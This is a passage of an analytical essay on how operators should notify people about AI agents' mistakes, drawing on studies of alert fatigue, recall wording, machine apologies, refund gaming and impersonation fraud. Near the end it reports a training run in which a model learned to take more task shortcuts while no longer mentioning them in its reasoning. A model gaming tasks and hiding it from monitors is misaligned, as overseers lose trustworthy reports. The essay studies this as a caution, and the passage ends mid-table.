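Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested the idea more directly with the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30%. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians didn't gradually stop responding to a new reminder in the months after the hospital introduced it, so the problem in this study was too many alerts at once and repetition, rather than declining attention over time. The study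 was observational, so visits with many reminders may also have been harder in other ways.

One possible remedy is to deliver messages in batches. Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to get their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got them three times a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. People who got none gained few of these benefits and were more anxious and more afraid of missing something.

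This is the only randomised experiment among these studies, but it measured how people felt, not whether they acted on an important message or how much they lost when one came late. It supports batching messages that can wait and gives some reason to doubt that silence would make people more comfortable.

### An agent that takes 200 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day for one person, handling her email, calendar and purchases, and somebody later reverses 2% of them. That makes 4 reversals a day, or 1,460 a year. If 1 reversal in 20 leaves her with something to do, such as phoning a colleague who has already read a mistaken email, she will have something to do 73 times a year, or about once every five days.

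The operator could send her a notice for each reversal, or one summary each evening. Or it could list all reversals on a page she can check, drawn from the action log, and write to her only about those she needs to act on.

| Design | Messages a year | Messages that need action | Longest wait for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice per reversal | 1,460 | 73 | None |
| Daily summary, skipped if empty | about 359 | about 66 | 24 hours |
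| Log, with notices only when she must act | 73 | 73 | None for those 73 |

The figures for the summary assume that errors occur independently. The chance of a day without a reversal is then 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so she would get no summary on only about 6 days a year. Real errors often come in clusters, as when the rental agent cancelled 400 bookings, which strengthens the case for grouping notices. If the same 1,460 reversals came in 73 bursts of 20, each on its own day, she would get 73 summaries, compared with 1,460 notices if each reversal were reported separately.

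With one notice per reversal, 19 out of 20 messages require no action from the recipient. She may well stop opening them and miss the one that does. The daily summary cuts the number of messages by three quarters, but it can arrive too late. If a rental customer's booking is restored at 09:50 and she doesn't find out until the evening, she may already have paid for another car at lunchtime.

The log avoids both problems, but she has to trust the operator to decide which reversals matter. If the operator wrongly files 10% of the 73 under "no action needed", she won't hear about 7 of them unless she checks the page, and most people probably won't. But she would miss about as many if she got a notice for every reversal and skipped 10% of the notices. Few people act on recall and breach notices, so an operator that sorts carefully will probably make fewer mistakes than a reader facing 1,460 notices.

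The advantage also shrinks if more reversals need action. If 1 in 4 did, the third design would send 365 notices a year, slightly more than the daily summary would, though the operator's main problem would then be the agent rather than the number of notices.

Operators could sensibly send urgent notices at once, keep the rest in the log, and send a short summary every week or month so that people know the log exists. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on reversals by agents, so operators should check how many urgent notices people act on, and how soon.

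All of this concerns people whose own agents make the errors. The 400 rental customers would each get only one message about one booking, which is unlikely to wear them out. But outsiders could still tire of notices if many companies used agents and each wrote separately. Someone who got one notice a month from each of 50 companies would receive 600 a year, and no single company would see that it was contributing to the overload.

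## Experiments on wording, apology and timing

Companies that contacted buyers directly got many more recalled products back than companies that issued a press release, but the two groups may have sold different goods. Experiments avoid this problem by giving similar people different versions of a message. Their main drawback is that participants usually know the dangerous heater or missing booking in the message isn't really theirs.

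### The wording of recall notices

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) tested a simulated online recall with 10,013 people in ten countries. Participants answered questions about a product they supposedly owned, such as a washing machine or an office chair, and a recall message appeared on the screen. When the message looked like an email to them, 25% clicked on it, compared with 17% when it looked like a banner advertisement. Those who clicked then saw the full notice, and 72% acted on it if it was direct, compared with 31% if it was general. Together, these results imply overall response rates of about 18% for direct messages and 5% for general ones.

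The experiment also varied the content and layout of the notice. By its own account, the report discusses only statistically significant experimental results, and it relies on focus groups rather than the experiment to describe how consumers react to wording. This suggests that rewording the notice made little measurable difference.

The focus groups show how people can misread a notice. One participant would have made "one or two coffees more" on a faulty machine if the notice had mentioned only overheating. The words "electric shock" made people want to stop at once. A red border caught some participants' attention but made the email look like spam to others.

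*Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), from the UK's business department (BEIS), describes a more direct test of wording. In an online experiment, 3,024 people read one of four notices about a washer-dryer that could catch fire. One was plain. The others added a picture of the danger, put the steps to take in a bulleted list, or told readers that the company strongly believed they might be affected.

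None of the changes had a significant effect on what people did. Between 39% and 44% asked for more information about recalls, depending on the version, and those who got it read for about a minute. People said they were about equally likely to respond to each notice, but those who saw the bulleted steps expected to respond sooner than those who saw the plain notice. The picture made people report more distress.

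In a separate part of the experiment, participants read two sentences about a heater that could give electric shocks, either with or without the word "voluntary" before "recall". Those who saw the word thought it slightly less dangerous to keep using the heater, by between 0.04 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale according to BEIS. That range looks like a 95% confidence interval around an estimate of about 0.11. Both groups were equally likely to understand that they had to act. BEIS didn't find the misunderstanding suggested by earlier Australian focus groups, that people take "voluntary" to mean they can keep the product.

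So the EU's ban on such words in recall notices has fairly weak experimental support. The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021), a summary of the larger report, recommended the ban after finding that most of the notices it examined could play down the risk. The ban still seems reasonable, because leaving out a word is easy and even a tiny effect matters when a product can kill. But deleting "voluntary" is unlikely to make many more customers respond.

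BEIS also cites research showing that people tend to read only the first sentence of a warning label. So the rental firm could begin its message with "Your booking is back" and put the steps for claiming the cost of another car in a short list below.

### Reassurance in breach statements

In *An incident may have resulted in a suspected data compromise* (2022), Shen, Zhang and colleagues asked 99 Americans to imagine that their bank had written to them about a data breach. After reading the first statement, 70.7% felt that the bank wasn't protecting their data. A second statement, in which the bank promised to protect their data better, left 36 people more confident, 23 less confident and 40 unchanged.

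The promise may have helped slightly, but the result is compatible with no overall effect. If the 59 people who changed their minds had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about one time in eight. There was also no comparison group, because everyone read the same statements in the same order.

Some participants who remained unconvinced wanted to know more about the bank's security measures. About 13% pointed to phrases such as "may have happened" and "some of our customers" as signs that the notice might be a formality, and a few suspected it was a scam. The rental firm would probably do better to name a specific measure, such as requiring a person to approve large batches of cancellations, than to write that it takes bookings seriously.

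The survey also produced some accidental evidence about delay, because the researchers hadn't dated the notice. Many participants assumed it had arrived on the day of the survey, about six months after the breach, and some took the delay as a sign that the bank was incompetent or untrustworthy. Nobody saw a version with a shorter delay, so the survey can't show how much confidence a faster notice would have saved.

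### Full and partial disclosure of the same error

Hospital claims data mix the effect of honesty with the effect of the error itself. Mazor and colleagues (2004), in *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors*, separated these effects by describing the same imaginary errors with different levels of disclosure. Members of an American health plan each read a case and said how they would respond.

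Full disclosure increased trust and satisfaction and made people less likely to say they would change doctors, but it reduced their wish for legal advice in only some of the cases.

The experiment compares a frank doctor with an evasive one. Everyone who read a case knew that something had gone wrong, so the experiment doesn't test how telling a patient about an error compares with keeping it secret. Its results therefore apply best to the 120 rental customers who had already read the cancellation email.

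### Apologies and explanations from machines

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people imaginary conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman because of a stereotype. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies from the chatbot. A *rote* apology said only "I'm sorry" before correcting the mistake. An *explanatory* one added the cause, for example that the chatbot had overlooked a time difference. An *empathic* one acknowledged the effect on the user, such as confusion and inconvenience.

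When the error was a wrong reservation time, people preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one and both to the rote one, and all these differences were statistically significant. When the error was a stereotyped answer, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because an explanation that blamed the training data could sound like an excuse. They had no clear preference among the apologies when the error was an invented citation.

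The reservation case is the closest match to the rental firm's error, and it favours an explanation. But of those who rejected the explanatory apology, about 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% of excuses or shifted blame, so a single sentence about the cause is probably safer than a paragraph.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards. The researchers wrote the explanations, and readers couldn't check them. A false explanation might have been just as popular, so the result is no reason for the rental firm to give a cause it hasn't established.

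In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), sixteen people each played 60 rounds of an online game about delivering medicines in a hospital. In each round, they could send a robot alone or steer it themselves. The robot was set to fail in a quarter of the deliveries it made alone, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used people's choices to estimate whether their trust in the robot was high or low, and how likely each message was to change it.

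| Message after a failed delivery | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The long explanation was the best message for regaining lost trust, but a successful delivery worked about twice as well, with a 0.21 chance of regaining it. The long explanations also mentioned a repair, such as a staff member cleaning the robot's camera, and news of the repair may have helped more than the length.

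These estimates are rough. Sixteen people playing 60 rounds each gives 960 rounds, so even if they had always sent the robot alone, it would have failed only about 240 times, or about 60 times for each kind of message. The difference between 0.10 and 0.04 could come from a few rounds. The robot also always gave some message after a failure, so the experiment didn't test whether any of the four was better than silence.

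In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help. Half the players saw only "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first.

| Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
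| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation made little difference at first, but by the end it had helped trust recover almost completely. If notices work the same way, an operator that surveys customers immediately after sending one could underestimate the value of explaining.

Results were less encouraging on a longer questionnaire that the players answered before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. LeCraw and colleagues objected to the same kind of comparison in the Massachusetts hospital study.

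The robot also had a good reason to refuse, while the rental agent made a mistake, so an accurate explanation might reassure customers less, or even worry them more.

### Repeated failures and broken promises

An apology may be less convincing the third time. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked 54 people to solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in every second one. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick a piece up. It then did one of three things:

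- It continued as if nothing had happened.
- It apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
- It named the mistake and apologised, and if a piece was misplaced or left behind, it corrected this itself.

When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. The vague acknowledgement worked about as well as the specific one. After a freeze, neither made a significant difference. Some participants had thought the pause was normal processing time, so an apology may only have drawn their attention to it.

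The freeze offers some support for not apologising to people who noticed nothing, but it is a poor comparison for the 280 rental customers because a freeze has no effects after it ends.

On average, trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and didn't change significantly after the next two. Whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or made three different kinds also made no significant difference to trust. People thought the robot less intelligent when its second failure was of a different kind than when it repeated the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

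Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that kept failing. According to Webb and colleagues, none of these fully restored trust in the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. However, the failures may have come too close together for trust to recover. If an operator's agent made the same error every month, customers' trust would have longer to recover between errors, but customers could also switch to another company in that time.

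Promises are especially risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to do better increased trust more than an explanation did. In another, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure.

The two results are compatible, since a promise can help until the machine fails again. An operator should therefore consider how likely another failure is before promising that there won't be one. The delivery robot succeeded 75% of the time, so its chance of completing five deliveries in a row was 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If the rental agent has a 1% chance each week of wrongly cancelling more bookings, it has about a 41% chance of doing so at least once in a year. "This won't happen again" would be a poor promise in that case, even though the agent works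 well in most weeks.

The firm could instead promise something it controls. For example, it could write that its agent can no longer cancel more than ten bookings without a person's approval. The agent might still make a mistake, but the firm would have kept its promise.

### When the agent fixes its own mistake

Machines may also regain trust by repairing the damage themselves. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite Lane and colleagues, who found that robots restored more trust by correcting their mistakes without asking than by waiting for permission or not reacting. In an online study by Lee and colleagues, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

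The puzzle experiment gives less support to self-repair. People trusted the robot about as much when it asked them to fix a misplaced piece as when it fixed the piece itself. Some participants liked being asked to help, while others thought the robot was passing its job on to them.

An operator shouldn't conclude that agents ought to repair databases without permission. In a puzzle, people can see whether the piece is in the right place, and a failed correction does little harm. An agent that restores the booking table incorrectly could erase the 09:30 customer's reservation without anyone noticing.

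### Admitting a fault before others reveal it

Psychologists call it *stealing thunder* when people reveal damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested this with mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). A defendant's earlier convictions did less damage to his case when his own lawyer mentioned them first than when the prosecution revealed them.

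Companies may benefit in a similar way. Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies, Two Sides of the Same Coin*, varied whether an imaginary company revealed its own problem or someone else did. When the company came forward, giving only the facts worked about as well as also trying to repair its reputation, for example by apologizing. When someone else exposed the problem, the company needed to do more than give the facts.

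The advantage can disappear if people see the admission as a tactic. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003), this happened when the opposing lawyer explained the tactic to mock jurors. A company that praises its own openness in a notice might create the same suspicion.

These experiments compare an early admission with exposure by somebody else, so they offer little evidence about an operator that expects nobody to find out. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could perhaps have avoided embarrassment by staying silent. There are good reasons to tell people anyway, but stealing thunder isn't one of them when exposure is unlikely. The rental firm's customers, however, will discover its error from the cancellation emails if it doesn't explain first.

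It may also help to explain an error again later. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot made a mistake and later tried to lead people out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed the robot if it had tried to repair trust straight after the mistake than if it did so during the emergency, when they were deciding whether to follow it. The rental firm still shouldn't delay its correction, because customers may be about to pay for another car, but it could briefly repeat the explanation when a customer next has to decide whether to let the agent change a booking.

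### Early notices that leave something out

At 09:10, after a monitoring tool has flagged the cancellations, the firm must choose between sending an incomplete notice now and a fuller one later. In the puzzle experiment, the robot's vague statement that something might have gone wrong preserved about as much trust as a full explanation. This is indirect evidence that an operator may lose little trust by leaving out the cause.

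However, the robot gave both messages at the same moment, so the experiment didn't test whether speed makes up for missing details. The participants could also find the mistake by looking at the puzzle. A customer who reads "something may have gone wrong with your booking" can't inspect the firm's database, and she might book another car because of the warning. An early notice would have to tell her what to do in the meantime, for example "Please don't book another car yet. We'll write again by 10:00."

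The firm could test this during a real incident by warning half the affected customers immediately, writing to the others only after it had restored their bookings, and counting how many in each group paid for another car. But one incident would involve far too few customers. If 9 in 400 customers normally book elsewhere and an early warning halves that number, the firm would need about 2,050 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than ten incidents of this size. The firm would also have to justify withholding a warning that it believed would help.

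### Imaginary errors and willing readers

Laboratory results are likely to exaggerate how many people respond to a notice. Most participants in the BEIS experiment said they were extremely likely to respond, although BEIS puts the usual response to recalls at 10% to 20%. In the study by Shen and colleagues, only 2% of participants said they would probably do nothing after the imaginary breach, but 19.2% reported having done nothing after a real notice. One of them complained that the notice hadn't said which card was affected.

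Researchers also pay participants to read the message, but one of the main problems with a real notice is that people may never open it. A bulleted list could seem useless in an experiment where everyone reads the text, but still help a hurried customer find the one step she needs. A long explanation may work well for someone who has agreed to spend an hour playing a game, but fail for someone standing at an airport.

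The losses in the robot experiments were small, which could also have affected the results. A misplaced puzzle piece does little harm, but a rental customer might lose $250 or miss a hospital appointment, and may care much more about a refund than about the tone of an apology. The experiments didn't offer compensation, so they can't show how the two compare.

The participants in those experiments were working with the machine and could decide how much to rely on it. Many people affected by an agent never chose it and may not know it exists. They might be less forgiving, or might just blame the company. A short game also can't show how people would react to their fifth notice in a year, when they may have stopped reading the notices or learned to use them to get refunds.

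### Trust that matches the system's reliability

Trusting an unreliable machine can hurt people, yet researchers often treat a message as successful if it increases trust. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, cites work arguing that designers should *calibrate* trust instead of maximising it. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.

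The delivery game shows why this matters. Players earned 50 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 if it failed, and earned 30 if they steered it themselves. With a 75% success rate, the average result of sending the robot alone was

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

Players would therefore have scored more on average by steering every delivery themselves. Sending the robot alone would have been worthwhile only if it succeeded at least about 87% of the time. Yet players with high trust sent it alone on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones.

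By this measure, the messages that best preserved high trust were the worst for players' scores. Denial kept trust high most often, so it would have encouraged players to keep making a losing choice. The calculation leaves out the time and effort of steering, which some players may reasonably have wanted to avoid. But this doesn't make denial a good message. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot was at fault, but accept it when it is true.

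The experiments on the delivery robot and the firefighting robot both measured trust after something went wrong. Only players in the firefighting game had good reason to trust the robot again after the explanation, because it really was helping someone else.

Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining what went wrong and acknowledging the mistake. This fits the results for chatbots and puzzle robots, but an unreliable agent can give the same explanation and acknowledgement as a reliable one, so readers also need some evidence of how often the agent fails. The rental firm could add that it had reversed 412 of the agent's 50,000 booking changes that year, if its records supported those figures.

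A better experiment would vary the agent's reliability as well as the wording of the notice. Researchers could give some people an agent that makes mistakes 2% of the time and others one that makes them 25% of the time, and test the same kinds of notice with both. A good notice would help people rely more on the first agent and less on the second. A notice that increased reliance on both equally would persuade people without helping them decide which agent to trust.

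## Models and field evidence on gaming

Customers can use an honest notice to claim money the operator doesn't owe them, and fraudsters can copy it. Companies and developers can exploit the rules about notices by announcing an error when few people are paying attention or by training an agent in a way that rewards silence.

### Customers who regret a purchase

Suppose a shopping agent buys an $80 pair of shoes for a customer who asked for exactly that pair. She changes her mind, and the shop doesn't accept returns. She has seen a notice that the agent bought the wrong items for other people, so she tells the operator that it bought her the wrong pair too.

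Let *p* be the chance that the operator believes her, *G* what she gains if it does, and *F* the penalty if it doesn't, such as a fee. On average she gains *pG* from success and loses (1 − *p*)*F* from failure, so a false claim pays when

pG > (1 − p)F.

Here *G* is $80, and suppose *F* is $100. If the operator accepts customers' claims without checking them and *p* is 0.9, the left side is $72 and the right side is $10, so she gains $62 on average. If the operator checks claims against its action log and *p* falls to 0.2, the left side is $16 and the right side is $80, so she loses $64 on average.

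Raising the penalty would be a poor substitute for checking. With *p* at 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed $720 to make the false claim unprofitable. That is far too much for a pair of shoes, and honest customers would sometimes have to pay it when the operator wrongly rejected their claims. In practice, there is often no penalty for a small false claim because the operator just rejects it. The claim is then still profitable on average at *p* = 0.2, but it costs the operator an average of $16 instead of $72.

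A log lowers *p* more when the customer's request was specific. If she wrote "buy the blue pair in size 40" and the agent did, the log shows that it followed her instructions. But no record can show whether the agent misunderstood a request like "find me some decent shoes".

Merchants already face this problem with card payments. A customer can ask her bank to reverse a payment, and merchants call it "friendly fraud" when she disputes a purchase she made herself. It's hard to say how common this is, because a merchant often can't tell a lie from a forgotten purchase, and some of the published estimates come from companies that sell protection against disputes. In 2023 Visa introduced a rule that lets merchants answer certain fraud claims with records of earlier, undisputed purchases that match on details such as the device. These records make it harder to deny a purchase, but they would help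 less with agents. A matching device shows that the order came from the customer's software but not that she wanted it, so the operator would also need a record of her instruction.

The rental firm can easily reject claims from people whose bookings the agent never cancelled. But any of the 400 customers could say that she paid for another car, and the firm can't check this in its log. Only 9 have genuine claims. If 1 in 40 of the other 391 made a false claim of the same size, the firm would pay out more on false claims than on genuine ones. It should ask for the final bill from the other rental company, and say so in the notice. Honest customers can find the bill in a minute or two, and anyone making a false claim would have to forge one.

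### Reasons that reveal the rule

A customer can also exploit a decision rule without inventing a claim. Hardt and colleagues study this in *Strategic Classification* (2015), as a game between a *Jury* and a *Contestant*. The Jury publishes a rule *f*, which gives each case 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The Contestant sees the rule and can turn a case *x* into a different case *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He chooses the *y* that maximises

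f(y) − c(x, y).

The Jury wants its decision on the altered case to be right for the original one. Since it moves first, it has to choose a rule with the likely alterations in mind.

Suppose the rental firm has noticed that customers often pad claims above $200 with extras such as an upgrade. It announces that staff will review claims above $200 and software will pay the rest automatically. If customers would give up to $40 to avoid a review, everyone with a claim between $200 and $240 will ask for exactly $200, and the firm will pay them all unchecked.

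The firm can respond by announcing a limit of $160 instead. A customer with a $190 claim will cut it to $160, because she loses only $30 to avoid a $40 nuisance, but a customer with a $230 claim won't, because she would lose $70. The software now pays only the claims that the firm wanted it to pay, but an honest customer who spent $190 gets back $30 less than she spent.

This works because the example has one number and a simple cost. For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even when the Jury knows the right answer for every case, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule. A firm with a handful of refund conditions can ignore these results, but an operator whose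 software weighs hundreds of details shouldn't expect to find a nearly optimal rule by calculation.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, point out that when a rule is kept secret rather than published, people try to learn it and game it anyway, and that secrecy can make the decisions worse. They define the *price of opacity* as the prediction error with a hidden rule minus the error with a published one, where both rules are designed to withstand gaming.

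Suppose the firm keeps its $160 refund limit but stops announcing it, and customers hear from friends that the limit is about $200. A customer with a $190 claim now asks for the full amount, which triggers a review the firm didn't want. If 30 of every 100 claims are between $160 and $200, the firm reviews those 30 by mistake. With a published limit, it would review none of them by mistake, so the price of opacity is 30 percentage points.

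Secrecy doesn't always backfire. If customers had never heard of a limit and simply claimed what they had spent, the firm could use a secret $200 limit and sort every claim correctly. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which the price of opacity is certain to be positive, and recommend publishing the rule in that case. In my example, secrecy helps the firm only while nobody is guessing the limit, which seems unlikely to last if the rule decides thousands of refunds. The people who claim most often will learn the limit before the 9 customers who may claim once in their lives.

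### What people do with a reason

Reasons can also help people follow a rule. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities, is a good place to test this because volunteer moderators and automated accounts remove many posts there and only sometimes explain why. A user who gets an explanation can use it to correct the problem or to look for a way around the rule.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations had lower odds of later removals, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the paper among people who run forums, one contributor concluded that each removal should come with a reason the user can act on, even a stock phrase from a menu.

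Other studies had similar results. The UF Warrington College of Business describes research on about 10,000 Reddit users, who broke fewer rules and wrote better posts after removals, especially when they got explanations or similar feedback. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which people who received explanations were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Explanations may also affect onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) reports that users of two large communities posted more after seeing explanations addressed to others.

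None of these studies assigned explanations at random, so moderators may have explained themselves mainly to users who seemed to have made an honest mistake. Users could also have had fewer removals because they learned to get bad posts past the moderators, rather than because they broke fewer rules.

The same ambiguity affects the largest study. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025. Zhou and colleagues classed users as resistant if moderators kept having to act against them, and as compliant if they neither resisted nor largely stopped posting. A user who got around the rules would therefore count as compliant, and they acknowledge that earlier research hasn't separated evasion from compliance.

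Zhou and colleagues did find that longer messages went with more resistance, and messages that explained causes went with less. Step-by-step reasoning went with less resistance when the user had broken a formatting rule, but with more when the problem was the account itself, for instance because it was too new. The researchers infer that reasons help when a rule is clear and the user can fix the problem, for example by reformatting a post.

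A randomised experiment gives better evidence on gaming. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against the community's rules and then warns the user or blocks the post. The experiment randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 users in 33 communities.

| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
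| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | 23,268 (43%) | 24,527 (53%) |

Users with the feature submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly overall, though they would be expected to fall if everyone was simply following the rules better. Among users who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had the feature. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people used the warnings to get past the automatic filter, leaving moderators to catch the posts.

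That last comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the feature discouraged some people from posting at all, so those who did post may have differed from the users without it. It is still plausible that the reasons helped many honest users and a few dishonest ones, and that the communities benefited overall because human moderators were still checking.

A refund desk could work in the same way. If the firm tells a customer "we can't pay this because your receipt is from the day before the cancellation", she can look for the right one. Someone who doesn't have one learns what date to put on a forgery, but the firm can still ask the other rental company whether the sale took place. Giving the reason is fairly safe if the firm can verify the fact behind it.

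### Fraudsters who imitate notices

A fraudster could write to the rental firm's customers: "Our agent cancelled your booking by mistake. Enter your card details for a refund." The message would be more convincing after a real incident, because customers might already know about it and expect a refund. The fraudster could also learn from news reports which company to imitate.

Companies can accidentally make impersonation easier. After its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax sent customers to a new website with an unfamiliar address. A software developer built a lookalike site to show how easily people could confuse the two, and Equifax's Twitter account then directed customers to the lookalike. The developer wasn't stealing data, but a criminal could have used the same kind of site to do so.

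The rental firm can avoid most of this by putting the notice in the customer's account as well as in an email, and by telling her to log in as she normally does. It shouldn't ask for card details, since it can refund the card she used for the booking. A detail a stranger wouldn't know, such as the pick-up date and town, also helps her recognise a real message. A full booking reference is riskier, because some travel companies let anyone with the reference and a surname open the booking.

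These precautions put little burden on the customer and make her less likely to suspect that a real notice is a scam and dismiss it. A few participants in the study by Shen and colleagues voiced that suspicion.

### Reports that reveal too much

Detailed incident reports can also reveal sensitive information to strangers. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on how organisations should report attacks on AI agents. A useful report may need to include the agent's messages, memory, permissions and tool use, any of which can contain personal data or trade secrets.

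The experts see a risk that someone will attack a system just to trigger a mandatory incident report, hoping it will reveal something confidential. An agent that helps write the report could also be manipulated into including information nobody meant to release.

Publishing only totals doesn't always hide which organisation had an incident. Suppose a public table lists six incidents in a category and a company reported five of them. The company can then tell that exactly one other organisation had such an incident. If only one competitor could have had it, the company knows which organisation it was.

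Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping full evidence in the log and disclosing only part of it, with different versions for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the incident, and for courts. For standardised reports, they prefer categories to free text, and want each category broad enough to cover a fair number of cases. These are expert opinions about risks, and the paper doesn't measure how often such leaks happen. They also warn that organisations may report too little if they fear exposing trade secrets.

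The rental firm could publish a breakdown of its 400 cancellations by branch, vehicle type and pick-up day. With 4 branches, 5 vehicle types and 10 days, there would be 200 combinations, with an average of 2 bookings in each. Someone who knew that a neighbour had hired a minibus might be able to pick out her booking. A breakdown by branch alone would average 100 bookings per branch. The customer needs the precise details of her booking, but she can get those in a private message.

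### Companies that choose their day

A company that must publicly announce a mistake may still be able to choose when. If it waits for an election or a major sporting event, fewer journalists will have time to cover the mistake.

*Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) found that American companies tended to announce data breaches on days when other big stories were competing for attention, and that investors reacted less to those announcements. Such a pattern is visible only across many companies. Nobody can tell from a single date whether a company was hiding its news, because some announcements will fall on busy days by chance.

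A longer deadline gives a company more days to choose from when it announces. Suppose 1 working day in 10 is a busy news day. A company that announces as soon as it can will hit a busy day 10% of the time. If it has 30 calendar days, as California allows for breach letters, it has about 21 working days to choose from, and the chance that at least one is busy is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%. With three working days, the chance is 27%. Many busy days are also predictable, so a company with a month can plan for one.

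Companies could meet a short deadline with a brief first notice and supply the cause later. They should also give the dates of the error, its discovery and the notice, so that readers can see any delay. A company can send a notice on time and still say very little, as the hedged breach letters show.

Direct messages are much harder to hide behind other news, because a customer who opens an email about her own booking learns what happened without relying on the press. Waiting for a busy news day could also leave the rental firm with more replacement cars to pay for.

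### Developers who penalise admissions

A developer can unintentionally teach a model to hide its faults. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

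Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For example, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, it would take 126 by the end, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall from 89 to 80 and might think the training was working. The real totals may differ because the 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, not confirmed shortcuts.

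This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. That supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

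Customers don't normally read an agent's reasoning, so the result isn't direct evidence about notices, but the same incentive could easily arise. Suppose two versions of the rental agent each make 10 errors, and the first reports 9 but the second reports only 3. A developer who trains the agent to minimise reported errors, or to please customers who dislike bad news, would favour the second. If the operator sends notices only when the agent reports an error, customers would also hear about fewer errors, and everyone might think the agent had improved.

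If the developer counted errors from the action log instead, it would see that one version reported 90% of its errors and the other reported 30%. The operator could base its notices on the same log.

### Which details to give

Most of the information an affected person needs is of little use to anyone else. The details that mainly help someone exploit the rules tend to be about other customers or how the operator makes decisions.

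| Detail | Use to the affected person | Use to someone exploiting it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
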